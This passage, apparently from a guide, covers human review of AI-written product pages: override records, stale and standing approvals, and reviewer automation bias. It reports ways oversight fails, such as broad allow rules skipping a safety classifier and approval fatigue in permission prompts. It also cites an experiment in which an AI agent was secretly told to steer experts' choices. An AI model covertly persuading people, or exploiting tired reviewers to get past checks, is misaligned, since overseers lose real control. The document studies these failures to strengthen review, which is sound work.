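| 5 | Copper bracelet, "cures arthritis" | Hold | Releases it, using decision 4 |

Both illegal claims are published, the glucose meter stays offline, and the knee support gets the right result by luck. Decision 5 is left over, so software that compares the lengths of the two lists would detect the error. But if a new product has been added to the end of the list in the meantime, there are again five fields and five decisions, and the comparison would miss it.

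If decisions shift by one place near the top of a long queue, the reviewers' work becomes nearly worthless. In the hypothetical batch of 10,000 fields, the gate stops 670 and reviewers release 538 of them, or about 80%. If the queue is in random order, the shift gives each field its neighbour's verdict, so good and bad fields alike have about an 80% chance of release. The shop then releases about 145 bad fields instead of 72, and 393 good ones instead of 466. Overrides would break even at a cost ratio of 2.7, the same as if fields were released at random. The log would still show a normal total of about 538 releases.

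LangChain's default mode also matches decisions to actions by position. It raises an error when the review condition changes for only some calls, which gives some protection, but the application that collects the decisions still has to return them in the order of the actions. If a review screen sorts the calls by product name and returns the decisions in that order, the list will have the right length, but decisions may be applied to the wrong calls.

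Position can also matter within a single step of a program. LangGraph, the software LangChain's agents run on, lets a developer pause a step to ask a person a question. When the person answers, LangGraph runs the step again from the beginning and matches the stored answers to the questions in order. LangChain describes this matching as "strictly index-based" and warns developers not to skip a question on some runs.

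Suppose a step pauses for a reviewer's decision on the blanket's description and then on its warning, skipping any field without an open finding. The reviewer approves the description. The step runs again and pauses at the warning, which the reviewer rejects. Meanwhile, somebody has removed "diabetes" from the list of banned words, so the next run skips the description. The warning now comes first and receives the first stored answer, the approval meant for the description.

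Matching decisions to requests by identifier avoids these shifts. The software gives each request a unique code, and each decision carries the code of the request it answers. If the monitor is removed from the list, its decision has no matching request and no effect, while the other four decisions still apply to the right products. A product added to the list has no decision yet, so it waits for one.

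LangChain's newer mode creates a separate review request for each tool call, and the reviewer's answer goes back under that request's identifier. According to LangChain, a request without an answer stays pending and its tool doesn't run. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents and plans to make it the default in the next major release. *LangGraph v0.4*, an earlier LangChain release note, explains that identifiers are useful because requests can arrive out of order when several tools run in parallel.

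In the default mode, a reviewer's edit includes the name of the tool to run, usually the original but possibly another. The newer mode also requires the name to stay the same, so a mistake in the review screen can't turn an edited request to save a draft into a request to publish it.

Identifiers work only if they are unique. If a bug gives three requests the same code, a table that stores answers by code can keep only one of the three answers. Strands Agents requires developers to give each question attached to the same event a different name, and suggests adding a prefix to avoid clashes.

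An identifier also shows only which request a decision applied to, not whether anyone thought about it. One of LangChain's code examples approves every pending request in a single line, and each approval has the correct identifier.

### What an override record should contain

A request's identifier connects the answer with the question, but the software may have to apply the override hours later, so it should also store a record for each override of what the question was about. The examples below are for the blanket's description.

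| Entry | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Record 48213 | The override releases another product with the same name |
| Field | Long description | It releases the short description or the whole page |
| Fingerprint of the exact content | 7f3a…c29e | It releases text that the reviewer never saw |
| Check and version | Disease names, version 14 | It lifts other checks on the same field |
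| Finding | "diabetes", in the second sentence | It covers another banned word further on |
| Reviewer | The reviewer's own account | Nobody can confirm that the person had permission |
| Reason | False alarm, the manual says the same | Nobody can tell a false alarm from an accepted fault |
| Expiry | 30 days | The override stays in force indefinitely |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software calculates from a text. Changing a single comma produces a different fingerprint, so software can check whether two texts are identical by comparing their fingerprints. With a standard method, the chance that two different texts share a fingerprint is negligible.

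The record needs to include the item and the field as well as the fingerprint. "Switches itself off after two hours" has the same fingerprint on both heaters, but it is true of only one. If a finding depends on two fields, such as a description that contradicts the warning, the record needs a fingerprint of each.

The fingerprint should also come from the text the reviewer saw, which may not be the text in the database when they click. Suppose a reviewer opens the blanket page at 9:00, the generator replaces the description at 9:05, and the reviewer clicks at 9:10 without reloading. If the software takes the fingerprint from the database when the click arrives, the record will match the new description, although the reviewer read the old one. The review screen should send back the fingerprint of the text it displayed, and the software should refuse the override if that fingerprint doesn't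 match the current text. Text that changes after the click causes different problems, which the expiry date only partly addresses.

The record needs an entry for the finding as well as the field and the check, because a check may stop one field for two reasons. A tea's description could say "People with hypertension should ask a doctor first" in one sentence and "Helps control hypertension" in the next. A reviewer who dismisses the finding on the harmless first sentence has not made a decision about the second.

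Some agent developers want similar records. In a forum discussion titled *Human-in-the-loop approval dashboard for LangGraph agents*, one participant asks for the reviewer's decision to be tied to a stable hash of the action, not just to a readable description. The system could then prove what the agent intended, what the reviewer approved, and whether the action that ran was the same one. This is a request, not a test of a working system, but the worry about readable descriptions is sound, because "Publish the blanket page" accurately describes every version of that page, including the dangerous one.

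### The release test

With these records, the software can run the same test each time it is about to publish a page:

1. Take the exact content that would go live and calculate a fingerprint for each field.
2. Run every gate that applies, and list the findings. If a gate can't run, stop there.
3. For each finding, look for an override with the same item, field, fingerprint, check, version and finding.
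4. Ignore any override that has expired, and any from a person who isn't allowed to override that check. If the check needs a second approver, look for two matching overrides from different people.
5. If even one finding has no valid override, keep its field blocked and show the reviewer which finding remains.
6. Otherwise publish exactly the content that was tested, and store which override released which finding.

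Before publishing a page, the system should check that every finding has an override. On the blanket page, this check keeps the page blocked because no override matches the warning. If the system checked only whether the page had an override, it would find the one for the description and publish everything.

The same comparison also prevents the other mistakes. The override for the heater with a timer has a different record number from the heater without one, so it doesn't apply to that heater. The override for "quiet" applies only to the check for unsupported claims, so it can't release "relieves asthma", which a different check flagged. If the software has stored the wrong one of the cushion's two descriptions, its fingerprint won't match that of the text the reviewer read.

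The bathroom heater's description has a valid override and its warning doesn't, so a shop that publishes each field separately would release the description without the warning. The simplest solution is to hold the whole page until every finding on it has an override or a correction. This loses some sales when the only remaining problem is in the image text, for example. A shop could instead list the fields that belong together, such as the description and the warning, and publish them only together.

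TanStack, a set of tools for building web applications, applies a similar rule to a queue of approvals. According to its *Multiple Interrupts*, the software submits nothing until every pending request has an answer, and the server then accepts either all the answers or none. That suits the fields of one page, but with unrelated products, a difficult decision about one herbal tea would hold up every other page in the queue.

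At Citibank, the three people who approved the payment thought the principal would stay in the bank, so nobody had approved sending it out. Software that required a matching approval for each amount leaving the bank would have found one for the interest but none for the $894 million in principal.

The test can't correct a bad judgement, though. If the reviewer reads the blanket's warning, wrongly thinks it is fine and overrides the finding, every entry in the record will match and the page will go live.

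### The cost in clicks

One objection to requiring a separate override for each finding is that it means more clicks, and reviewers who have to click too often get tired and stop reading. The records would then contain detailed decisions that nobody really made. These might be worse than vague records because they look like evidence of careful review.

The number of clicks the shop would save by deciding once per page depends on how the findings are spread. Suppose the 10,000 fields in the hypothetical batch belong to 2,000 pages with five fields each, each stopped field has one finding, and the findings fall at random. The 670 stopped fields would then be on about 586 pages, so deciding once per page would save only about 84 of 670 decisions, or one in eight.

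If the reviewer judges one finding on each page and the software applies that decision to every stopped field there, the shop releases about 81 bad fields instead of 72, and about 10 fewer good ones. Saving nine decisions for each extra bad release seems like a poor trade for warnings but a tolerable one for titles.

The objection is much stronger when a check flags many items for the same reason. Suppose a manufacturer supplies 40 heaters, and the warning on each contains the sentence "It is not safe to leave this heater unattended". The phrase check stops all 40. Few reviewers will read the same sentence 40 times with equal care, and it is unreasonable to ask them to. Fixing the check would be better, but the pages may be due today.

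In this case the software can group the findings. It shows the reviewer the sentence once, with the number of products, their names and any differences between the fields. The reviewer can remove products from the group before deciding. When the reviewer overrides the group with one click, the software creates 40 override records, each with its own item, field and fingerprint. The release test stays the same because every finding has its own matching override.

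Identical text isn't always enough reason to group fields. The warning about unattended heaters is true of all 40, but "Switches itself off after two hours" is true only of those with a timer. For a claim about the product, the software should group two fields only if the data sheet line supporting the claim is also the same. If a field contains anything besides the shared sentence, the reviewer has to see that too.

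Grouping by type of request is much less safe. TanStack offers a shortcut that approves a whole queue at once, but it works only if all the requests are of the same kind and no answer needs extra information. This prevents some accidents, but a reviewer could still approve 40 unrelated claims at once.

The software also has to show the reviewer what is in the group. In 2022, a Citigroup trader overrode hundreds of soft warnings with one click when only 18 lines of the list were visible. For the heaters, the screen could show the shared sentence at the top and, below it, only the products whose fields otherwise differ. If 38 are identical and two have an extra line about extension leads, the reviewer reads three things instead of 40.

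## Approvals that outlast or outgrow what was approved

A reviewer can read the right field, judge it correctly and still release something they never saw, because the text changes after approval or the approval also covers other pages. A stale approval stays in force after the content, or the check that tested it, has changed. A standing approval also covers future cases of the same kind, such as every page with a certain phrase. Stale approvals are usually accidental, while people create standing approvals on purpose, though often without realising how much they cover.

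### How an old approval releases new text

Suppose the shop publishes a page only if it has passed the checks and a reviewer has approved it.

1. On Monday at 10:00, a reviewer reads the page for an oil-filled radiator. The description ends "Switch it off before you go to bed", which agrees with the manual. The page has no findings, and the reviewer clicks "Approve".
2. The software sets the page's status to "approved".
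3. On Tuesday at 2:00, the manufacturer sends a new data sheet that mentions a timer. The generator rewrites the description, which now ends "Set the timer and let it warm the room while you sleep".
4. The phrase check searches the new description for "safe to leave", finds nothing and passes it.
5. The publishing program looks up the page's status, finds "approved" and puts the page online.

Nobody has read the new sentence, but Monday's reviewer is still logged as the approver. The error occurred in step 2, when the software attached the approval to the page instead of to its words. Fingerprints in the override records wouldn't have helped, because the page had no finding to override. The shop has to store a fingerprint of every field with ordinary approvals too, and check those fingerprints against the current fields before it publishes.

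### Tying an approval to exact content

Programmers have the same problem. On GitHub, a website where many software teams keep their code, a team can require someone to approve each pull request (a proposed set of changes) before anyone merges it into the main version. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes an option that dismisses stale approvals. GitHub records the differences between the old and proposed code when someone approves the request. If those differences later change, GitHub cancels the approval, and nobody can merge the code until someone approves it again.

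Teams have to switch on the option that requires re-approval when code changes after it has been approved. OpenSSF's security guide *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* recommends doing so, because otherwise a developer can alter approved code without a colleague approving the changes.

An approval can also go stale because of a change elsewhere. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) announced that approvals would lapse if the merge base, the common starting point of the two versions being merged, changed after the review. GitHub usually keeps the approval if that change brings in nothing new. The same update stopped GitHub from adding up approvals from separate pull requests that pointed to the same code. Teams had been able to merge changes this way even when no single pull request had enough approvals.

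European payment law ties approvals to fewer details. Under Article 5 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a customer who confirms an online payment must see the amount and the payee, and the confirmation produces a code that is valid only for that amount and payee. Banks may accept each code only once because a duplicate payment causes further harm. Publishing the same page twice doesn't, so the shop can reuse an approval for identical text, though it shouldn't do this for emails to customers.

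What counts as a change depends on how the software identifies what was approved. The European Banking Authority notes that the regulation doesn't specify how a bank identifies the payee, which could be by account number. In that case, correcting the spelling of the payee's name would presumably leave the code valid.

For a batch of payments, the code must match the total amount and the list of payees. This wording seems to let €100 move from one payee to another, because neither the total nor the list would change. An approval for 40 product pages should therefore include a fingerprint of each page, not just the number of pages.

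The payment rule works because lawmakers could name the two details that matter most. Nobody can list in advance which words of a safety warning matter, and deleting "not" reverses its meaning, so the safest rule for text is to void the approval after any change of wording. Software can compare prices by value, so changing "£43.99" to "43.99 GBP" doesn't need another review.

### Which changes should void an approval

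Approved text can become outdated even if nobody edits it. If the heater's list price rises from £43.99 to £45.99 overnight, its page still shows the old price, and the page's fingerprint still matches the version the reviewer approved. The shop therefore also needs a fingerprint of the source data behind each field.

| What changed overnight | Does the old decision stand? |
|---|---|
| The field's own wording | No |
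| A field that belongs with it, such as the warning beside a description | No, someone has to read the two together |
| Data that the text relies on, such as the price or the intended use | No, even if the text is the same |
| Other data, such as the stock level or carton size | Yes |
| A check, which now fails the text | No, the new finding needs its own decision |
| A check, which still passes the text | Yes |
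| The rule behind a finding that a reviewer overrode | No, the reviewer judged the old rule |
| The page's layout | Yes, unless the new layout hides a warning |

If the check is an AI judge, replacing its model counts as changing the check, even if the instructions stay the same.

Voiding more approvals than necessary annoys reviewers. Bazarova, in *Why are my reviews being dismissed in my pipeline*, a help page for a software-release tool, describes teams that approve several pull requests and then merge the first. GitHub dismisses the approvals on all the others, although their contents haven't changed. The shop could cause the same annoyance with its list of banned disease names. If the whole list has one version number, adding "gout" voids every override about "diabetes". Giving each entry its own version number avoids this.

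An approval request can also go out of date while it is pending. If a request may wait a long time, OpenAI advises developers to store their code's version number with the paused run and to resume the run with the matching version. That should keep the agent from behaving differently after the pause. The shop should still use the current version of its checks, though, since the lawyers may have banned a claim while the page was waiting.

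### How standing approvals spread

A reviewer who grants a standing approval has usually seen one example, and the software determines what else counts as the same kind. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, an application can offer an "always approve" choice that covers further calls to the same tool for the rest of the run. The choice is stored with the run, so it still applies if the application saves the run and resumes it days later.

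For the shop, the tool might be the one that publishes a page. If a reviewer picks "always approve" on a harmless page for a doormat, that approval covers every page published afterwards until the run ends, including those for heaters. The automatic checks still apply, but a shop that meant to require both a pass and an approval now relies on those checks alone. In the hypothetical batch of 10,000 fields, it would release about 20 bad fields instead of 8.

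A standing override is worse because it also cancels the automated check. The disease-name check stopped 510 fields in that batch. A reviewer who decides case by case releases 452 of them, including 24 with illegal claims. A standing override releases all 510. It saves the reviewer 510 readings and releases 22 more good fields, but it also releases 36 more with illegal claims, about one for every 14 readings saved.

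Many people grant broad approvals to stop a program from interrupting them. Users of Claude Code can write an allow rule so that the program stops asking about a certain kind of command. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had such a rule for shell commands, which control the computer directly, in June 2026. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so allowing Python is nearly the same as allowing any command. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. Either about half or about a quarter of users therefore had a rule that broad, and some of them probably thought they were approving one script.

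Anthropic's auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run, because commands they cover would otherwise skip the classifier. Narrower allow rules still apply. This is a sensible compromise, because it limits the riskiest permissions without deleting anyone's settings. But the broad rules apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode, even if the user wrote them months ago and has forgotten them.

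### One cartoon, removed many times

A mistaken decision, once stored, can also keep blocking good content. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of three police officers beating a person on the ground. Meta, which owns Facebook, removed it 16 months later. A human reviewer had mistakenly added the image to a database of material from criminal organisations, and Meta's software automatically removed matching images.

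In *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that users had appealed against 215 removals of the cartoon and won 210 of the appeals, or 98%. The user whose case reached the Board had lost. According to Meta, its second review upheld that removal under a different policy, on violence and incitement. Meta later accepted that both decisions were wrong.

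Each successful appeal restored one post but left the image in the database, so the software kept removing other copies. The appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers around the time of this removal, but nobody had taken the image out of the database a month later, when the Board raised the case. Meta didn't let the Board publish the total number of removals.

The software matched the right image, but the original judgement was wrong, so exact matching didn't help here. Meta told the Board that two reviewers had to agree before an image was added to this kind of database. That requirement was supposed to prevent such mistakes.

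The Board recommended that Meta review a stored decision when users frequently win appeals against it, and that Meta limit how long the review takes. A few successful appeals could be enough to trigger the review. If users win 10% of appeals by mistake when a stored decision is correct, and the mistakes are independent, they would win all of the first three appeals only once in a thousand times. Suspending the entry after three such wins would be much better than waiting for 210.

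A wrongful removal at least angers a user, but a standing approval that releases bad content may draw no complaint, and it suppresses the finding that would have alerted a reviewer. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied a similar problem in a public collection of rules that security teams use to detect suspicious activity. When a rule raises too many false alarms, people add an exclusion that stops it from raising alerts in specific circumstances. Over nine years, they added 5.4 exclusions for every one they withdrew. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years, and most removals happened soon after the exclusion was added.

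Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that people review a rule when it raises an alert, so an exclusion removes the alerts that would prompt someone to review the exclusion. They didn't test this explanation directly, and many of the old exclusions may still be correct. But the explanation fits the cartoon case, where people noticed the error because it kept causing visible harm, and were still slow to fix it.

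### Suppressed warnings in software code

Programmers use tools that warn about likely faults in their code. A programmer can suppress a warning on one line with a comment, or suppress it for a whole file or project. This makes code a good place to compare narrow and blanket overrides.

In *Quieting the Static*, Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) examined suppressions in open-source Java projects. Those written into the code itself mostly covered a single method (a small unit of code) or class (a larger one). Those in separate configuration files were broader, and more than a fifth of them covered a whole package or project.

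*An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tracked suppressions in ten Python projects. Of 1,873 suppressions, 952 (50.8%) no longer suppressed anything. Some remained after developers had fixed the fault. Another 99 still used a check's old name after the tool's makers had renamed it.

A suppression that hides no warnings does no harm until it applies to new code. Hu and colleagues found 59 suppressions that later hid additional warnings, including six that had previously hidden none. One, at the top of a file, originally hid three warnings and later hid 56 more, all about a different part of the program. In 36 of the 59 cases, different people edited the file when the suppression was added and when the extra warnings arose.

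Whole-file suppressions accounted for 34 of the 59 cases but only about 6% of all suppressions in the latest versions of the projects. Single-line suppressions made up 55% of the total but only four of the cases. The two counts cover slightly different periods, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. If the shop's reviewer must override "diabetes" in one sentence, an override for that sentence is far less likely to hide a later error than one for the whole description.

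The two studies differ on why developers suppress warnings. Liargkovas and colleagues classed only 4–5% of the suppressions they sampled as false positives, while Hu and colleagues classed 34% of suppressed warnings that way. Much of the gap may come from definitions, because Liargkovas and colleagues counted separately the many cases where the tool had recognised a pattern correctly but its assumptions didn't fit the code. They also judged that 27% of the suppressions in configuration files, and about a third of those in the code, hid correct warnings about problems that developers had put off fixing. The dismissal of a false alarm can stand for a long time if the text doesn't change, but a dismissal that postpones fixing a real fault needs a deadline.

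### Expiry, renewal and withdrawal

How long should a standing approval last? Let $c$ be the cost of renewing it, $\lambda$ the chance per day that it turns wrong, and $d$ the damage per day while a wrong approval stays in force. If the shop renews it every $T$ days and each renewal catches any problem, an approval that turns wrong stays in force for about $T/2$ days on average. As long as $\lambda T$ is small, the expected daily cost is roughly

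$$\frac{c}{T}+\frac{\lambda d\,T}{2},$$

which is lowest when

$$T=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda d}}.$$

Suppose a renewal takes £1 of a reviewer's time and an approval turns wrong about once in 1,000 days. If a wrong approval does £5 of damage a day, the shop should renew it every 20 days. For a minor matter such as title length, at 5p a day, the interval is 200 days. For a claim that could cause a fire, at £5,000 a day, it is about 15 hours, which is so short that the shop shouldn't grant a standing approval. These inputs are guesses, but the interval varies with the inverse square root of the damage, so an estimate of the damage that is four times too high only halves the interval.

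Reviewers can still miss a wrong approval at renewal. If they notice it 60% of the time, the best renewal interval in the first example drops from 20 days to about 13.

Time limits alone don't control how much an approval releases, because a generator can produce thousands of pages in a day. The European Commission's payment rules also limit the amount and number of payments. A bank may skip the full confirmation for online payments of up to €30 each until they total €100 or there have been five in a row, depending on which limit the bank uses. For a series of equal payments to the same payee, the customer confirms the first payment and any change to the series. The shop could similarly let a standing approval for one manufacturer's "suitable for people with diabetes" claim release 50 fields before a reviewer looks again.

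At renewal, the reviewer should see a sample of the content released under the approval since the last review. The original example was presumably fine, and a reviewer who looks at it again learns little about the other 49 fields. If nobody responds to the renewal request, the approval should lapse. Citigroup's emergency threshold from March 2020 stayed in place for two years because nobody was required to renew it.

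Expiry dates can make renewals pile up. If reviewers make 538 overrides in one morning and each lasts 30 days, all 538 come up for renewal on the same morning a month later. The shop can spread the dates over several weeks, starting with the most dangerous checks. It can also delete standing approvals that have released nothing for a few months. Joelsson (2025), in *RFR*, discusses a proposed Java compiler feature that would help with this in code by warning programmers about suppressions that suppress nothing.

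When a reviewer finds that a standing approval was wrong, cancelling it prevents new bad pages but leaves the earlier ones online. The shop also has to find those pages and review them again, so it needs to know which approval released each field. Meta eventually did the equivalent for the cartoon by reversing all the remaining removals and the penalties on users' accounts.

### Does constant re-approval train people to click?

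One objection to voiding approvals after every change is that it creates more requests, and people who get too many requests stop reading them. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, but only 3% of single permission requests. Inattention may not explain the whole gap, because plans leave more room for taste. But in an Anthropic experiment, paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At that rate, review is hardly better than a standing approval, which blocks none.

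This is a strong argument against needless requests, and the shop can avoid most of them. A language model may word a description differently each night even if the data sheet hasn't changed. If the shop regenerates all 2,000 pages every night, reviewers could find 10,000 changed fields every morning. If it regenerates only the pages whose source data has changed, say 5% of them, and voids approvals only for the changed field and one related field, reviewers get 200.

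GitHub offers a milder option for changes that need many reviewers. Old approvals stay valid as long as someone other than the person who made the latest change approves it. GitHub recommends dismissing stale approvals instead if a team worries about someone slipping unapproved content into approved work. In the shop, the milder rule would keep a lawyer's Monday approval valid once another reviewer approved Tuesday's radiator description. That would be fine if only the title had changed, but the lawyer had approved a description that told customers to switch the radiator off at night.

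## Why reviewers approve content that contains errors

Suppose each of the shop's approvals covers only the exact text reviewed, so a reviewer has to read the radiator's new description before it goes online. One sentence tells customers to leave the radiator on while they sleep, which contradicts the manual, but the reviewer still approves the description.

There are three common explanations. The first is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes or to miss what it fails to flag. Here the reviewer may have seen a confidence score of 9/10 and no findings, and assumed the sentence was fine. The reviewer may also have missed the error because errors are rare, and someone who has read hundreds of good descriptions stops expecting a bad one. The third explanation is approval fatigue, since the reviewer may have made so many decisions that clicking had become a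 habit.

A reviewer who is paying full attention can also approve an error if nothing on the screen contradicts it, as with the heater's price of £34.99, so rest and reminders won't prevent these mistakes.

The log looks the same in all four cases, so to tell them apart, the shop has to show reviewers comparable known errors and change one condition at a time.

| Cause | What to change | Reviewers catch more errors when |
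|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The AI's score, reasoning and findings | The screen hides a misleading score or finding |
| Rarity | The share of bad fields in the batch | Bad fields are common |
| Approval fatigue | The number of decisions made beforehand | The error comes early in the session |
| Missing evidence | The source shown beside the text | The source is visible |

According to Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, people searching for rare targets usually find fewer of them and also raise fewer false alarms. They become more reluctant to object to anything. A tired reviewer who approves by habit would show the same pattern, so we can't use false alarms to tell whether rarity or fatigue is the cause.

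### Following a wrong suggestion

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms (breast X-rays), each shown with a suggested grade that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, reports that inexperienced readers graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but very experienced readers' accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

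That gap combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Measuring the harm alone requires a comparison with people who get no suggestion. Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro made that comparison in five experiments with 3,132 people, described in TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*. Participants answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. When an AI gave them deliberately wrong answers, their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly, so carelessness alone probably doesn't explain it. Still, people answering difficult quiz questions have little to check the AI against, unlike people reviewing a description with the manual beside them.

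Automation bias isn't always so strong. *Black Box Warning*, an article about AI in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that software had wrongly labelled as showing an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in only about a quarter of cases.

People can also adopt an AI's reasons without noticing. In an experiment by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin for Anthropic, 50 experienced analysts used an AI agent to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. The analysts made four choices about method, each between two reasonable options. For each choice, the researchers picked an option at random and secretly told the agent to argue for it. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Analysts who had already stated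 a preference changed it in 60% of cases if the agent disagreed, and in 6% if it agreed.

Both options were defensible and the agent had been set up to persuade, so these weren't errors. The agent had less influence on the final recommendation, which depended more on the numbers. When it favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured a different approach. This smaller influence is mildly encouraging for a reviewer who can look up the facts.

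But 77% of the analysts reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer, and only 15% credited the agent. A shop that asks reviewers to write a reason for each override may therefore get the AI's reason in the reviewer's words. Akeneo's screen shows the AI's reasoning beside the text, which would make it easy to copy. The reason would look like independent evidence that the text is true, even though the reviewer had checked nothing.

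Reviewers find it harder to notice that they have missed an error when the system didn't flag it, because they have no suggestion to disagree with. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert programmers reviewed code with the help of AI-written reviews. The AI reviews helped them find more minor problems, but didn't increase the number of serious problems they found or save them time. The AI's comments had redirected their attention. Something similar could happen on a product page if a finding about a long title draws the reviewer's attention away from the safety warning.

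### Doctors who sent faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested a situation closer to the shop's, because their reviewers read AI-written prose. They asked 20 primary-care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, in a simulation with fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled a medicine's name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

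Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that when 20 doctors reviewed AI-drafted patient messages, 13 to 15 of them failed to deal adequately with the error in each of the four faulty drafts, and 35–45% sent each faulty draft unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four. On average, doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

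At least 65% of the doctors left each error in place, but at most 45% sent the draft without editing it. So at least one doctor in five changed something in the draft and still sent the error. A company that treats an edit as proof of careful reading would be wrong about those doctors.

Rarity and fatigue seem unlikely to explain most of these misses, since more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty and there were only 18 to read. The researchers suggested, however, that the many sound drafts lowered the doctors' vigilance. Automation bias is also plausible, since 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance. But every message came with an AI draft, so the study can't show how many of these errors the doctors would have made without one. A doctor who didn't know the current vaccination advice might well have written the outdated version unaided.

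The simulation may also overstate how willing doctors are to send drafts unchanged at work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all those they used. These edits don't show how many errors got through, because doctors in the simulation also left errors in drafts they edited.

### Missing errors because they are rare

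In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool in cluttered pictures, a task somewhat like checking airport baggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Some of those misses may happen because people press the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff had 20 young adults search for tools among photographs of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The group without that key missed 31% of the rare tools. The group with it initially missed 27%, but noticed many of these tools a moment after pressing "absent" and corrected their answers, which reduced the misses to 10%.

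| Task | Misses when half the cases had a target | Misses when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in cluttered pictures (Wolfe and colleagues) | 7% | 30%, at 1% of pictures |
| Tools among photographs, no corrections (Fleck and Mitroff) | 10% | 31%, at 2% of pictures |
| The same task, with corrections (Fleck and Mitroff) | 4% | 10%, at 2% of pictures |
| Cancers in mammograms (Evans and colleagues) | 12% | 30%, at about 1% of mammograms |

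Radiologists seem to miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Fleck and Mitroff had doubted that rarity mattered much in radiology, where people spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray instead of under three. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a test session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, so the signs of those cancers were visible to people who expected to see cancer.

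The comparison is imperfect because the first session took place during ordinary work, while the radiologists knew the second was a test. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real. That makes rarity a better explanation, but doesn't prove that it was the cause.

Visual search is a better comparison for reviewing text than older vigilance experiments, which often used brief signals that people could miss by looking away. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that in screening, the image stays up until the expert moves on. A product page also stays up until the reviewer moves on. The pace may be similar too. One person reading all 10,000 fields in the hypothetical batch during a six-hour day would have about two seconds for each.

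But finding a tool in a picture takes no reading or outside knowledge, while a reviewer can only spot the radiator error by understanding the sentence and comparing it with the manual. The laboratory miss rates therefore shouldn't be treated as estimates for product pages. It seems reasonable to expect that reviewers of prose also object less as errors become rarer, but none of these experiments tested that.

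How hard an error is to spot also matters. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Reviewers might similarly notice an empty warning field even if they rarely see one, but overlook a missing "not".

Reviewers may also miss a rare kind of error even when errors in general are common. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who corrects prices all morning might therefore be poorly prepared to notice a dangerous instruction.

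Automated checks make this problem worse for people who review the content they pass. In the hypothetical batch, 180 of the 670 fields that the gate stops are bad, or 27%. Only 20 of the 9,330 fields that it passes are bad, or 0.2%, which makes them rarer than the tools were in either laboratory study. Rarity is therefore a good explanation for errors that reviewers miss in the passed fields, though not for those they miss in the stopped fields. The comparison of release rules assumed that reviewers catch 60% of bad fields in both groups, which is probably too high for the passed fields.

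### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic's study of August 2026 measured what people do when a program repeatedly asks for permission. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but did not know what was being tested.

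They refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to reconstruct the full result:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

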